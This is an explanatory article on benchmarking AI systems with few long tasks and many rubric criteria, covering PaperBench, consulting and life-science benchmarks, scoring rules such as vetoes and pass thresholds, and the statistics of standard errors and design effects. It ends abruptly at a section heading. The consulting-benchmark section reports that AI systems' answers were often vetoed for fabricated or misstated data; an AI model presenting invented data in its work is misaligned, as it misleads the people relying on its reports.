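# Evaluating AI on complex tasks with few test items and many grading criteria

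## From many short questions to a few long tasks

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual benchmark used to be a long list of short questions with one right answer each. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a well-known example. Software can check such answers against a key at almost no cost, so an evaluator can ask thousands of questions, which reduces the influence of chance on the final percentage to very little.

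Many newer benchmarks have far fewer tasks, often a few dozen, and each task is a long piece of realistic work. Such work rarely has a single right answer, so evaluators list what a good result must contain, sometimes in hundreds of separate points, and check the result against each one.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical question of the older kind, which asks which material has a certain band gap and a certain density of defects. The expected answer is gallium nitride. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work from the data company Surge AI, describes a task of the newer kind. Someone is preparing the first reports on a new client's fund and wants to know whether anything should stop them from going out today. The request comes with 13 files. In those files, a price in South African cents has been entered in the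 accounts as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. A good memo identifies the error, quantifies it, recommends holding the reports back, and does not flag prices that follow the firm's rules as errors. The memo has to meet 20 separate requirements.

In this example, the request and its files make up one *task*, a single test item that a system attempts as a whole. Each of the 20 requirements is a *criterion*, and the *rubric* is the full list of criteria, with weights if some matter more than others. A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task. Two runs by the same system at the same task can differ because a language model's output is partly random. The *grader* is the person or model that judges whether an answer meets a criterion.

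Published papers use these words loosely. Sharma and colleagues often call a single criterion a "rubric". *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses "task" for a type of work, such as summarising legal cases, and calls the test items "samples". Anyone comparing the sizes of two benchmarks has to check what their makers counted.

### Why the tests shrank

The old tests stopped being informative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the large benchmarks consist of fairly simple questions, that many models now answer nearly all of them correctly, and that the questions bear little resemblance to what people use the models for. Ruan and colleagues similarly argue that the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA are less realistic because they were designed to be easy to mark. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier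 AI Capabilities* (2026), questions from prominent benchmarks also often end up, verbatim or closely paraphrased, in the text developers use to train new models, which inflates scores.

Realistic tasks are expensive to create because they need experts. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts that law students and experienced attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or close to $4,000 per contract. Their other examples include FrontierMath, with about 300 problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and MLE-Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions. Sharma and colleagues report that producing 101 research questions and their rubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, about 28 hours per question. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, took about 1,200 person-hours for 120 tasks, and it saved effort by using one rubric for every six tasks.

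The supply of ideas and the time needed can sometimes limit the number of tasks more than money does. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each task began with an unpublished research idea that a scientist, nearly always from a US national laboratory, was willing to share, along with the conditions that a follow-up paper would have to meet. Ten scientists supplied 15 such ideas. Nine AI systems then produced 135 papers in 1,943 hours of computing, more than 14 hours per paper, and grading took another 63 hours.

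The same benchmark shows why evaluators want so many criteria. None of the 135 papers met every condition, so counting only complete successes gives all nine systems a score of zero. The share of criteria met does separate the systems, ranging from 44% for the weakest to 84% for the strongest on the criteria specific to each research idea. Narrow criteria also make grading more manageable, since it is much harder to judge whether a paper is good than to check whether the logs contain the numbers in a table.

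Adding a task can take days of an expert's time, plus hours of computing for every system that attempts it. Adding a criterion to an existing task takes only a little more writing and one more judgment per run, so evaluators have written many criteria for few tasks.

### PaperBench

The most thoroughly documented case is PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025. In each of its 20 tasks, a system receives a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, with some clarifications by its authors, and has to reproduce the paper's results by writing all the code from scratch. The system may browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code and does not see the rubric. When the attempt ends, the evaluators run the code on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from numbers the system typed in.

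Each rubric is a tree. Its root is the claim that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. This claim is divided into the individual contributions, then their parts, and so on down to requirements so specific that an expert who knows the paper could check one in under 15 minutes. These lowest-level requirements, the leaves, are the criteria that the grader marks as pass or fail. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Replication means matching the results, so the last kind would be enough in principle. Starace and colleagues included the others so that a system that writes correct code but never gets it to run still earns some credit.

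Every point in the tree has a weight relative to its neighbours, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Take an invented paper with a main method (weight 3) and a side experiment (weight 1):

| Branch | Criterion | Weight within branch | Met? | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method (3) | Code for the method is correct | 1 | yes | 18.75% |
| Main method (3) | Training runs to the end | 1 | yes | 18.75% |
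| Main method (3) | Accuracy matches the paper | 2 | no | 37.5% |
| Side experiment (1) | Code is correct | 1 | yes | 12.5% |
| Side experiment (1) | Result matches the paper | 1 | yes | 12.5% |

The main method scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the side experiment scores 1. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625, or 62.5%, although it meets four of the five criteria. Scoring by the weighted share of criteria met gives *partial credit*. PaperBench's headline figure is the average score over the 20 papers.

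The real trees are much bigger. They contain 8,316 criteria in all, an average of 416 per paper. The smallest tree has 94 nodes and the largest 2,551, counting branching points as well as leaves. Each rubric took an expert several full days of work and went through several weeks of drafting and review with one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard, which makes the benchmark difficult to extend even for someone with the money.

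Using the benchmark is also expensive. A 12-hour run on one paper with o1, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $400 in model fees. Grading by hand took an expert tens of hours per attempt, so the team built an automated grader on a smaller model, o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt. At those prices, one pass through all 20 papers cost about $8,000 for the runs and $1,320 for the grading. Three runs per paper, as in the team's main experiment, would cost about $28,000 for a single system. A cheaper version of the benchmark only checks whether the code looks right, which cuts grading to about $10 per attempt, but its scores correlate only weakly with those of the full version.

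Prices have fallen since. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) paid about $33 per paper to run GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, in OpenAI's Codex software. But grading one set of 20 attempts with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, or $42 per attempt. Grading had become more expensive than running the attempts, and Chen and colleagues describe its cost as a serious limit on repeating the evaluation. Cheaper runs also don't reduce the cost of writing rubrics, and PaperBench still had 20 papers in their 2026 experiments, the same number as in 2025.

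### How many tasks, how many criteria

Other benchmarks make this trade-off differently. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), also from OpenAI, tests research skills in biology and drug discovery. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) uses management consulting assignments. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers replicating findings in the social and behavioural sciences.

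| Benchmark | Source | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Starace and colleagues | 20 | 8,316 | 416 |
| ReplicatorBench | *ReplicatorBench* | 39 | 3,128 | 80 |
| Consulting benchmark | Asthana and colleagues | 70 | about 1,390 | 20 |
| ResearchRubrics | Sharma and colleagues | 101 | 2,593 | 26 |
| DAYJOB | Finley and colleagues | 130 | about 6,090 on the 100 public tasks | 56 in healthcare, 66 in finance |
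| LifeSciBench | Liu and colleagues | 750 | 19,020 | 25 |

Each of the two approximate totals is the average number of criteria per task multiplied by the number of tasks. The consulting benchmark has about 20 criteria per task: an average of 14.9 pass-or-fail checks, plus five broader qualities, such as analytical rigour, that an expert scores from 0 to 3.

LifeSciBench has more than twice as many criteria as PaperBench and 37 times as many tasks, so a long list of criteria does not by itself force a benchmark to be small. It could include 750 tasks because each one only requires a system to read a question and any attached files and give one answer, with no 12-hour session on a rented graphics processor and no code to execute afterwards. A group of 173 scientists also shared the writing, averaging a little over four tasks each. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language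 Models* (2026) lists another case, CL-bench, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria.

At the other end, the consulting benchmark has short rubrics and still only 70 tasks. Former consultants from large firms graded the work, and a second expert reviewed every set of grades. With three AI systems, that meant reading 210 long documents twice. DAYJOB lies somewhere in between. Its tasks would take a professional about 14 hours on average in healthcare and 17 in finance, but model use for the best-scoring system cost only $7.10 per healthcare run and $11.47 per finance run. Running that system five times on each of the 130 tasks therefore cost around $6,400, before grading.

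Benchmark designers can largely choose how many criteria to use. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial work, has 20 tasks, as PaperBench does, but 38 to 49 criteria for each. Designers have much less choice over the number of tasks, because it depends on what each task costs to write, run and grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based testing, calls expert authorship both the "quality ceiling" of such benchmarks and a "scalability wall".

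### Samples, error and power

People mostly want to know how well a system would replicate machine-learning papers in general, or at least papers of this sort, rather than these 20 in particular. Statisticians call the wider set of possible tasks the *population* and the tasks in the benchmark a *sample* from it. The usual formulas assume that the sample is random. This isn't strictly true of PaperBench, which selected suitable papers from those the conference had singled out for presentation, but it is the natural assumption to start with.

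A different sample would have given a different average. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population, due to the luck of the draw. Bowyer and colleagues give the textbook formula:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores, which measures how widely they scatter around their average.

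Suppose a system attempts four tasks and scores 50%, 50%, 50% and 10%. The average is 40%, and the scores differ from it by 10, 10, 10 and −30 points. The squares of these differences add up to 1,200. Dividing by *n* − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 400, so the standard deviation is 20 points. The standard error of the average is 20/√4 = 10 points. Halving it would take four times as many tasks.

A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual formula is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives roughly 20% to 60%. If many evaluators each drew their own sample of tasks and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the population average. But this formula assumes a large sample. With four tasks, the multiplier should be about 3.2, under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and the interval widens to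 between 8% and 72%.

On PaperBench, for example, Chen and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5%, but its scores on single papers ranged from 1.5% to 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Dividing that by the square root of 20, the number of papers, gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The usual interval, two standard errors either side of the average, runs from about 22% to 37%.

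*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose two systems truly differ by 20 points, and each attempts its own four tasks, with a standard error of 10 points as above. The standard error of the difference between them is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. By the usual test, the difference is statistically significant only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 28 points. The chance of seeing a gap that large is about 29%, so the test would miss the real 20-point difference roughly seven times in ten. With 16 tasks per system and the same scatter, the threshold falls to about 14 points and power rises to about 81%, just above the 80% researchers usually aim for.

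## How grades on many criteria become one score

The standard errors above are calculated from one score per task. Evaluators get that score by combining 15, 50 or 400 separate grades under one of several rules. The same piece of work can score near the top of the scale under one rule and zero under another.

### One answer under several rules

Take an invented task. The owner of a bakery wants a plan for a second shop and hands over the first shop's accounts and the draft lease for the new premises. A clause in the lease forbids baking there. An AI system writes a tidy plan with correct figures, in which the new shop bakes its own bread. The rubric has six criteria, in the order in which an expert would work through them:

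| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses the rent stated in the lease | 2 | yes |
| 2. Adds up the opening costs correctly | 3 | yes |
| 3. Notices the ban on baking and plans around it | 5 | no |
| 4. Forecasts sales from the first shop's accounts | 4 | yes |
| 5. Calculates how long the shop needs to recover its costs | 4 | yes |
| 6. Fits on two pages | 2 | yes |

Partial credit, which PaperBench uses, is the share of criteria an answer meets, either counted equally or weighted by points. A *pass threshold* turns that share into pass or fail, and the strictest threshold, 100%, requires every criterion. Under a *veto rule*, one serious failure overrides all the other grades. With *ordered levels*, an answer reaches a level only if it meets every requirement up to that point, so any requirements it meets after its first failure don't count.

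| Rule | Result for the bakery plan |
|---|---|
| Partial credit, equal weights | 5/6 = 83% |
| Partial credit, by points | 15/20 = 75% |
| Pass threshold of 70% of points | pass |
| Pass threshold of 85% of points | fail |
| Every criterion required | fail |
| Veto on criterion 3 | 0 |
| Ordered levels | level 2 of 6 |

An owner who signed the lease because of this plan would be committed to a bakery where they couldn't bake, and would probably agree with the zero. The 75% is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the system can read accounts and make a forecast.

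### Requiring every criterion

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, counts an attempt as a success on its leaderboard only if the output meets all the criteria, on the grounds that every criterion is essential. The resulting score is easy to interpret because it is the chance that a system completes a random task from the benchmark in one attempt.

The drawback is that the figure depends heavily on the length of the rubric. Suppose a system meets each criterion with probability 95%, independently of the others. The probability of meeting all *k* of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times:

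$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81 \qquad 0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

So the same system would pass 81% of tasks with four criteria and 46% of tasks with 15. On an average-length PaperBench rubric, which has 416 criteria, it would need a 99.8% chance of meeting each one to have an even chance of a perfect score. But according to *AgentTime* (2026), which compares the scoring rules of many benchmarks, PaperBench has no pass rule, while another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, counts only a perfect score as a pass.

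Assuming independence is pessimistic. In practice, a system tends to meet most of a task's criteria or miss most of them, and this positive correlation raises the chance that it meets them all. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the system meets every criterion, while the other half are hard and it meets each criterion with probability 90%. The average is still 95%, but the system now passes 83% of tasks if each has four criteria and 60% if each has 15. If a task's criteria were always met or missed together, both pass rates would be 95%.

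On the consulting benchmark of Asthana and colleagues, which has about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 58.2% of the checks. If the checks were independent, it would have passed all of them on about 3 tasks in 10,000, but it did so on 14.3% of tasks. Asthana and colleagues compare this figure with the best result on APEX-Agents, 24.0%, and note that a perfect score is easier to get on APEX-Agents because it has only about four criteria per task.

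When a system must meet every criterion to pass, a long rubric can make a good system look poor. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 questions about realistic spreadsheets, and an attempt passed only if it met all of the task's criteria, about 11 on average. The best configuration, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, that would correspond to meeting about 92% of them. The true share could be lower, because a system can reach the same pass rate with a lower average when the criteria are correlated.

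All-or-nothing grading also discards information about failed attempts. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate a phone, argues that pass rates understate what the systems can do. It reports that they met between 29% and 81% of criteria on average, but those averages include completed tasks, so they don't measure partial progress on failed ones. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests research skills, reports that attempts scoring zero under all-or-nothing grading still passed 52% to 66% of the individual test cases.

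One compromise is to require only the criteria that matter most. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 difficult software tasks, the rubric sorts criteria into classes by severity. An attempt must fully meet every criterion in the top two classes to pass, but misses in the lower classes don't block a pass. If 4 of 15 criteria are essential, the system from the example above passes 81% of the time instead of 46%. However, someone has to decide in advance which criteria are essential.

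### The long-form tasks of the UK AI Security Institute

The British government's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, made an early attempt to build that kind of judgment into a rubric. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes how the institute measured whether language models could guide a person through a laboratory procedure. Each task requires complete step-by-step instructions, such as those for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants.

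The main score has ordered levels from 0 to 10. Experts wrote requirements for each level, which include all the requirements of the levels below. For the petunia task, an answer must meet two requirements to earn at least 1. It must identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables, and it must place the resistance gene in the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells with their own DNA, because that DNA doesn't travel in pollen. Higher levels also require the laboratory details and troubleshooting advice. A language model grades the answer by working up through the levels until it finds a requirement the answer fails, then returns the highest level the answer has fully met. The model grades each answer ten times, and the median is the final score.

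This score is meant to reflect how likely the procedure is to work if someone follows it. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something fundamental and would fail as written. An answer that scores 5 or higher counts as "feasible", and a 10 means near-certain success. The grader rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, compared with 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but human experts overruled many of the feasible grades they checked.

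Stopping early fits the purpose because good later steps don't make instructions more useful if a vital step is missing. But it can hide large differences between answers. Pencharz and colleagues describe two answers that both score 2 out of 10 because they lack the same component. With that component added, one would score 3 and the other 8. The team therefore added a second score, which is the percentage of points earned on a single list of requirements from all levels, with each item worth 1 to 4 points depending on its importance and difficulty. Neither score can be calculated from the other. The level score estimates whether the instructions would work, and the points measure how much of the relevant knowledge they contain.

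The level score also depends on the order of the requirements. Failing a trivial requirement at level 2 can limit an answer to 1 out of 10, while an answer that fails a serious requirement at level 9 loses very few points. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of experts set the levels and the feasibility threshold, and that a larger group's consensus would be better.

They also suggest two ways to get more information from a failed answer. A second language model with access to the rubric could hint at the missing requirement and let the first model try again, and the score would be the number of hints the first model needs to reach 10 out of 10. Or evaluators could split the task into sub-tasks, estimate the chance of success at each, and multiply. Five sub-tasks at 90% each would give 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for the whole task. Multiplying again assumes independence, but the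 separate estimates would show which sub-task is weakest.

### The consulting benchmark

The benchmark that Asthana and colleagues published in May 2026 applies several of these rules to the same answers. Each of its 70 tasks comes with two to four input files, many of which contain traps, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. In one task, the target length of a customer call appears to be 5.5 minutes, but a footnote corrects it to 6.2. Three AI systems attempted every task: o3-deep-research from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research from Google, and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic with web search.

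Each answer receives two sets of grades. The first is the percentage *V* of pass-or-fail checks that it passes. The second consists of the expert's scores from 0 to 3 on the five broader criteria: accuracy of the data, soundness of the analysis, relevance, correct execution, and format. Their average is *r̄*. The "relaxed" score gives the two sets equal weight on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{relaxed score} = 0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar r}{3} \times 100$$

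The "strict" score is the same, except that a zero on any of the five expert criteria reduces the whole score to zero. An answer is "accepted" if it has no zeros, gets an average of at least 2.5 from the expert, and passes at least 80% of the checks.

Suppose an answer passes 80% of the checks and the expert gives it 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The expert average is 2.6, the relaxed and strict scores are both 40 + 43.3 = 83.3, and the answer is accepted. If the expert finds invented data and changes one of the 3s to a 0, the average falls to 2.0. The relaxed score is still 73.3, but the strict score is zero and the answer is rejected.

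| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Expert average (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Answers with at least one zero | 7 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Answers accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

(A few sentences in the paper rank the systems in the opposite order, apparently a remnant of an earlier version. The main results tables agree with each other.)

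On the strict score, o3 leads Claude by 22.9 points, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). The acceptance rates do not distinguish the systems, since experts accepted 11 answers from o3 and 9 from each of the other two. They accepted o3's answer but not Claude's on 10 tasks, and Claude's but not o3's on 8, which is about what we would expect if the two were equally good. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no system produced an acceptable answer.

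About half of o3's lead comes from the veto, since the gap is only 11.3 points on the relaxed score. The experts gave o3 exactly 35 zeros, so all seven of its vetoed answers must have received zeros on all five criteria. Those answers had almost no points to remove, so the veto lowers o3's average by less than 0.1 points. Claude's 29 vetoed answers had about two zeros each and would have averaged about 28 points without the veto. The most common reason for the vetoes was fabricated or seriously misstated data. With seven answers scoring zero on every criterion, o3 seems to have had a few complete failures, although Asthana and colleagues interpret its even spread of zeros across the criteria as a sign that it fails "proportionally rather than catastrophically".

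In the acceptance rule, by contrast, the veto can never change a decision, because an answer with one zero can average at most 12/5 = 2.4, which is already below the required 2.5. Asthana and colleagues found that the veto didn't change any decisions, but they keep it as a safeguard for future cases.

The continuous score and the acceptance rate disagree because o3 produced fewer very bad answers than the other systems but hardly more excellent ones, and the acceptance rate counts only answers that reach a high threshold. Gemini had the highest strict score on the most tasks, about 26 of the 70 after splitting ties, compared with 25 for o3 and 19 for Claude. The systems also did well on different kinds of tasks. Claude led on tasks that require breaking a problem into unstated parts, scoring 65.0 to o3's 46.7, but scored only 12.8 on tasks with an elaborate prescribed format, where Gemini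 scored 68.0. These subgroups have only 13 and 18 tasks, so the figures are rough.

Asthana and colleagues recommend the continuous score for research and the acceptance rate for deciding whether a system is ready for use. That seems sensible, as long as nobody takes equal acceptance rates as evidence that two systems are equally good.

### Where the threshold lies

A pass threshold does not always hide differences. On LifeSciBench, the biology benchmark with 750 tasks, an answer passes if it earns 70% of the points. Liu and colleagues report both the mean score and the pass rate for five models:

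| Model | Mean score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The models rank in the same order on both measures, but the gap between first and last is 17.7 points on the mean score and 23.1 on the pass rate. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on the mean score and 10.4 on the pass rate. The wider gaps in pass rate show that these models differ in how often they produce good answers, as well as in how badly they fail. They don't make the pass rate the more sensitive measure, because pass-or-fail results also vary more from task to task.

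The two measures can still differ widely on a single task. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to a missed constraint, the wrong evidence, an unfinished calculation or the lack of a usable conclusion.

Changing the threshold can change which system scores higher. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require outside tools such as search engines and databases. A grader checks each answer for about five factual claims and awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. The paper uses a threshold of 75% but also reports results for 50% and 90%. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 87.2% to 84.1% at the 50% threshold and by 70.6% to 69.5% at the 75% threshold, but loses by 48.9% to 55.0% at the 90% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently gets fewer answers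 mostly right than GPT-5.4 does, but more of them entirely right.

With so few claims per task, each one also changes the score by a large step. An answer to a task with four claims can miss one and still pass at 75%, but at 90% it has to get all four fully right. The overall rankings at 50% and 75% are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.965, and Bandi and colleagues describe the choice between thresholds as a matter of reporting. The choice matters more when comparing two models with neighbouring ranks.

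*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a threshold with a mild veto. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a suitable bag for under $75 or planning a trip. A grader scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the result passes if the weighted average reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Even a result with a 4 on every part fails, because it reaches 80% at most. The best systems passed 54.55% of the tasks. Among four high-scoring systems, 57% of the parts scored below 5, but 72% of those lost only one point. Huang and colleagues decided against giving each factual check its own veto, because a single problem, such as a cited page that won't load, may hardly matter to the user.

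### Whether partial credit rewards useful work

Partial credit uses all the grades, gets some information from hard tasks, and can distinguish systems with the same pass rate. *APEX-Agents* reports the percentage of criteria met as well as its pass rate, and notes that the percentage is more useful for training because it rewards progress. The objection is that a response may earn points for some parts without being useful to the person who asked.

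Under plain partial credit, an empty response can earn a substantial score because of how some criteria are written. In GDP.xlsx, some criteria forbid a particular error, and others apply only under a condition. For example, if the response mentions a tenancy, it must describe the property correctly. An empty response meets both kinds. Garre and colleagues classify their criteria by form, and by their count an empty response would meet about 263 of the 791, or a third. Requiring a response to meet every criterion solves this, because each rubric contains at least one criterion that demands content. A less drastic solution would be to give credit for avoiding an error only when the response contains something that could have been wrong.

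A second example from the same benchmark is harder to repair. A user asked for the codes that identify housebound patients in a clinical database. There are eight, and GPT-6 Astra listed three, all correct. The request also had a part about arthritis, and across both parts the answer met four of seven criteria, or 57%. Anyone who searched the database with this list would be using fewer than half of the housebound codes and could not tell from the list that the rest were missing.

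Point weights can have a similar effect. One published LifeSciBench task provides data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue and asks for one or two targeted treatment recommendations. Its rubric awards 30 points for sorting the tissue into clusters, 9 for the first of five possible drug targets and its statistics, and 25 for the treatment recommendations. If the other four targets are also worth 9 points each, which would bring the total to 100, an answer that recommends no treatment could still score 75 and pass.

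Measuring how often a high rubric score goes with a wrong result requires tasks that have both a rubric and a final answer that software can check. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 24 such tasks. In each, an AI system receives raw data on which genes are active where in a tissue and must reach a scientific conclusion, such as which gene programs mark the parts of a tumour most closely related to its metastases. The system picks its answer from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can grade it. Each task also has a rubric for the working, with criteria for key decisions such as making the right comparison or avoiding a known trap.

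Four language models applied the rubrics to 792 runs, of which 47 (5.9%) had reached the correct conclusion. Successful runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric and failed runs 45.8%. A randomly chosen successful run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failed run about 79% of the time. The correlation between rubric score and success is only 0.24, partly because so few runs succeeded. Even a rubric that ranked every successful run above every failed one would reach a correlation of only about 0.5, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

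So the rubric scores carry some information about success, but they are a poor substitute for it. Only 34.2% of runs in the top tenth by rubric score had the right answer. Diks and colleagues read 75 of the runs and found some in which the system did most of the analysis properly but chose the wrong final answer. The checkable answers are also imperfect, since a fixed answer key can exclude a valid conclusion that its makers didn't foresee. And because these rubrics grade the working, the result may not apply to rubrics that grade a finished report.

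Rubric scores also differed between models by more than their success could explain, a more serious finding for anyone comparing systems. Among runs on the same task with the same outcome, some models scored up to 26.8 points lower than expected and others up to 11.6 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most correct answers, 8 out of 72, with an average rubric score of 46.5%. GPT-5.4, run in the same software, got 4 right but averaged about 63% on the rubric. Diks and colleagues suspect that the scores partly reflect a model's working style. They rank models by their final answers and use rubric scores only to diagnose where runs go wrong.

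## What counts as one observation: the task, the run or the criterion

The standard error of an average is *s*/√*n*, and so far *n* has been the number of tasks. PaperBench has 20 tasks, but one pass produces 8,316 grades. Using 8,316 as *n* would give a tiny standard error, which might lead someone to conclude that 20 tasks are enough.

One remark by Starace and colleagues could lead a reader to make that calculation, though they don't make it themselves. They list as a limitation that PaperBench has only 20 papers and would ideally cover more of the field's research. But they add that "focusing on the number of papers can be misleading", because each rubric has hundreds of nodes and the benchmark therefore tests systems on thousands of different requirements.

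### Thousands of different requirements

The rubrics have hundreds of criteria on average, but they range from 69 to 1,963, and half have fewer than 200. The five longest rubrics contain 65% of all the criteria, and the longest alone contains almost a quarter. The headline score is an average over papers, so the 1,963 grades on one paper together count as much as the 69 grades on another.

It is harder to accept that the criteria are all separate observations. Of the 1,963 criteria in the longest rubric, 1,815 are about whether some part of the experiments ran. Starace and colleagues also ordered the criteria so that later ones depend on earlier ones, so a system that gets a method wrong will usually miss the results that the method should produce. The most extreme dependence is on a single script, which must run all of the submission's code. A submission without that script fails every criterion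 about execution or results, which make up 1,837 of the criteria in the longest rubric and 56% of those across the benchmark.

The rubrics list 8,316 separate requirements, but a system often meets or misses many of them for the same reason. How much this matters depends on how strongly the grades within a paper are correlated.

### Why correlated grades are worth less

Suppose a pollster wants to know how a town will vote and questions every member of 20 large families. Relatives tend to agree, so the pollster learns less from a family's tenth answer than from the first answer of a new family. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures this tendency. It is 0 if answers from the same family are no more alike than answers from different families, and 1 if relatives always agree. In a benchmark, tasks correspond to the families and grades to the answers.

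Take *n* tasks with *m* criteria each. Let every grade have variance σ², and let any two grades from the same task have correlation ρ, while grades from different tasks are uncorrelated. Adding up the *m* grades of one task gives *m* variance terms of σ² each, plus *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. The variance of the task's total is therefore

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

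The totals of different tasks are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up to *n* times this amount. To turn the grand total into an average, we divide it by *nm*, which divides the variance by *n*²*m*²:

$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

If the grades were independent, the variance would be σ²/*nm*. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the amount by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of grades by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent grades that would be equally precise:

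$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are big. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests that contain many variants of the same prompt. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. At 3.4, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

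PaperBench's groups average 416. If we treat its rubrics as equal in size, the 8,316 criteria are worth this many independent ones:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Ceiling for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,316 | none |
| 0.05 | 21.7 | 383 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 84.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 208.4 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 415.8 | 20 | 20 |

The last column comes from writing the same variance in another way:

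$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

As *m* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. Even an infinitely long rubric would leave a variance of ρσ²/*n*, which is what *n*/ρ independent grades would give. With 20 tasks and ρ = 0.2, that limit is 100 independent grades, and PaperBench's 8,316 criteria are already equivalent to 99. Doubling the length of every rubric would raise this to 99.5, while spreading the same 8,316 criteria over 40 papers would raise it to 196. With 20 papers, the criteria would be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent grades only if ρ were below about 0.018.

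The derivation assumes that criteria are equally correlated and that rubrics are equally long. In fact, two criteria about the same experiment will have more in common than two from different parts of a paper, but this matters little because the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Unequal rubric lengths matter more. If an evaluator pooled all 8,316 grades with equal weight, the long rubrics would dominate, and at any substantial ρ the result would be about as precise as an average over nine rubrics of equal length. PaperBench avoids this by scoring each paper first and then averaging the scores.

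### How correlated the grades are in practice

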